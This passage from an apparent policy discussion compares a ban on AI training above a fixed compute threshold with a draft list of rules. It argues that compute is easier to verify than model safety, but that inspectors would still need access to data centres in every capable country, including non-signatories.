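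A ban above a fixed amount of computation would be easier to check than the draft list, because inspectors would only have to measure how much computation a developer used, without judging whether the resulting model was safe. Inspectors would still need access to data centres in every country able to build such a model, including countries that had not signed.
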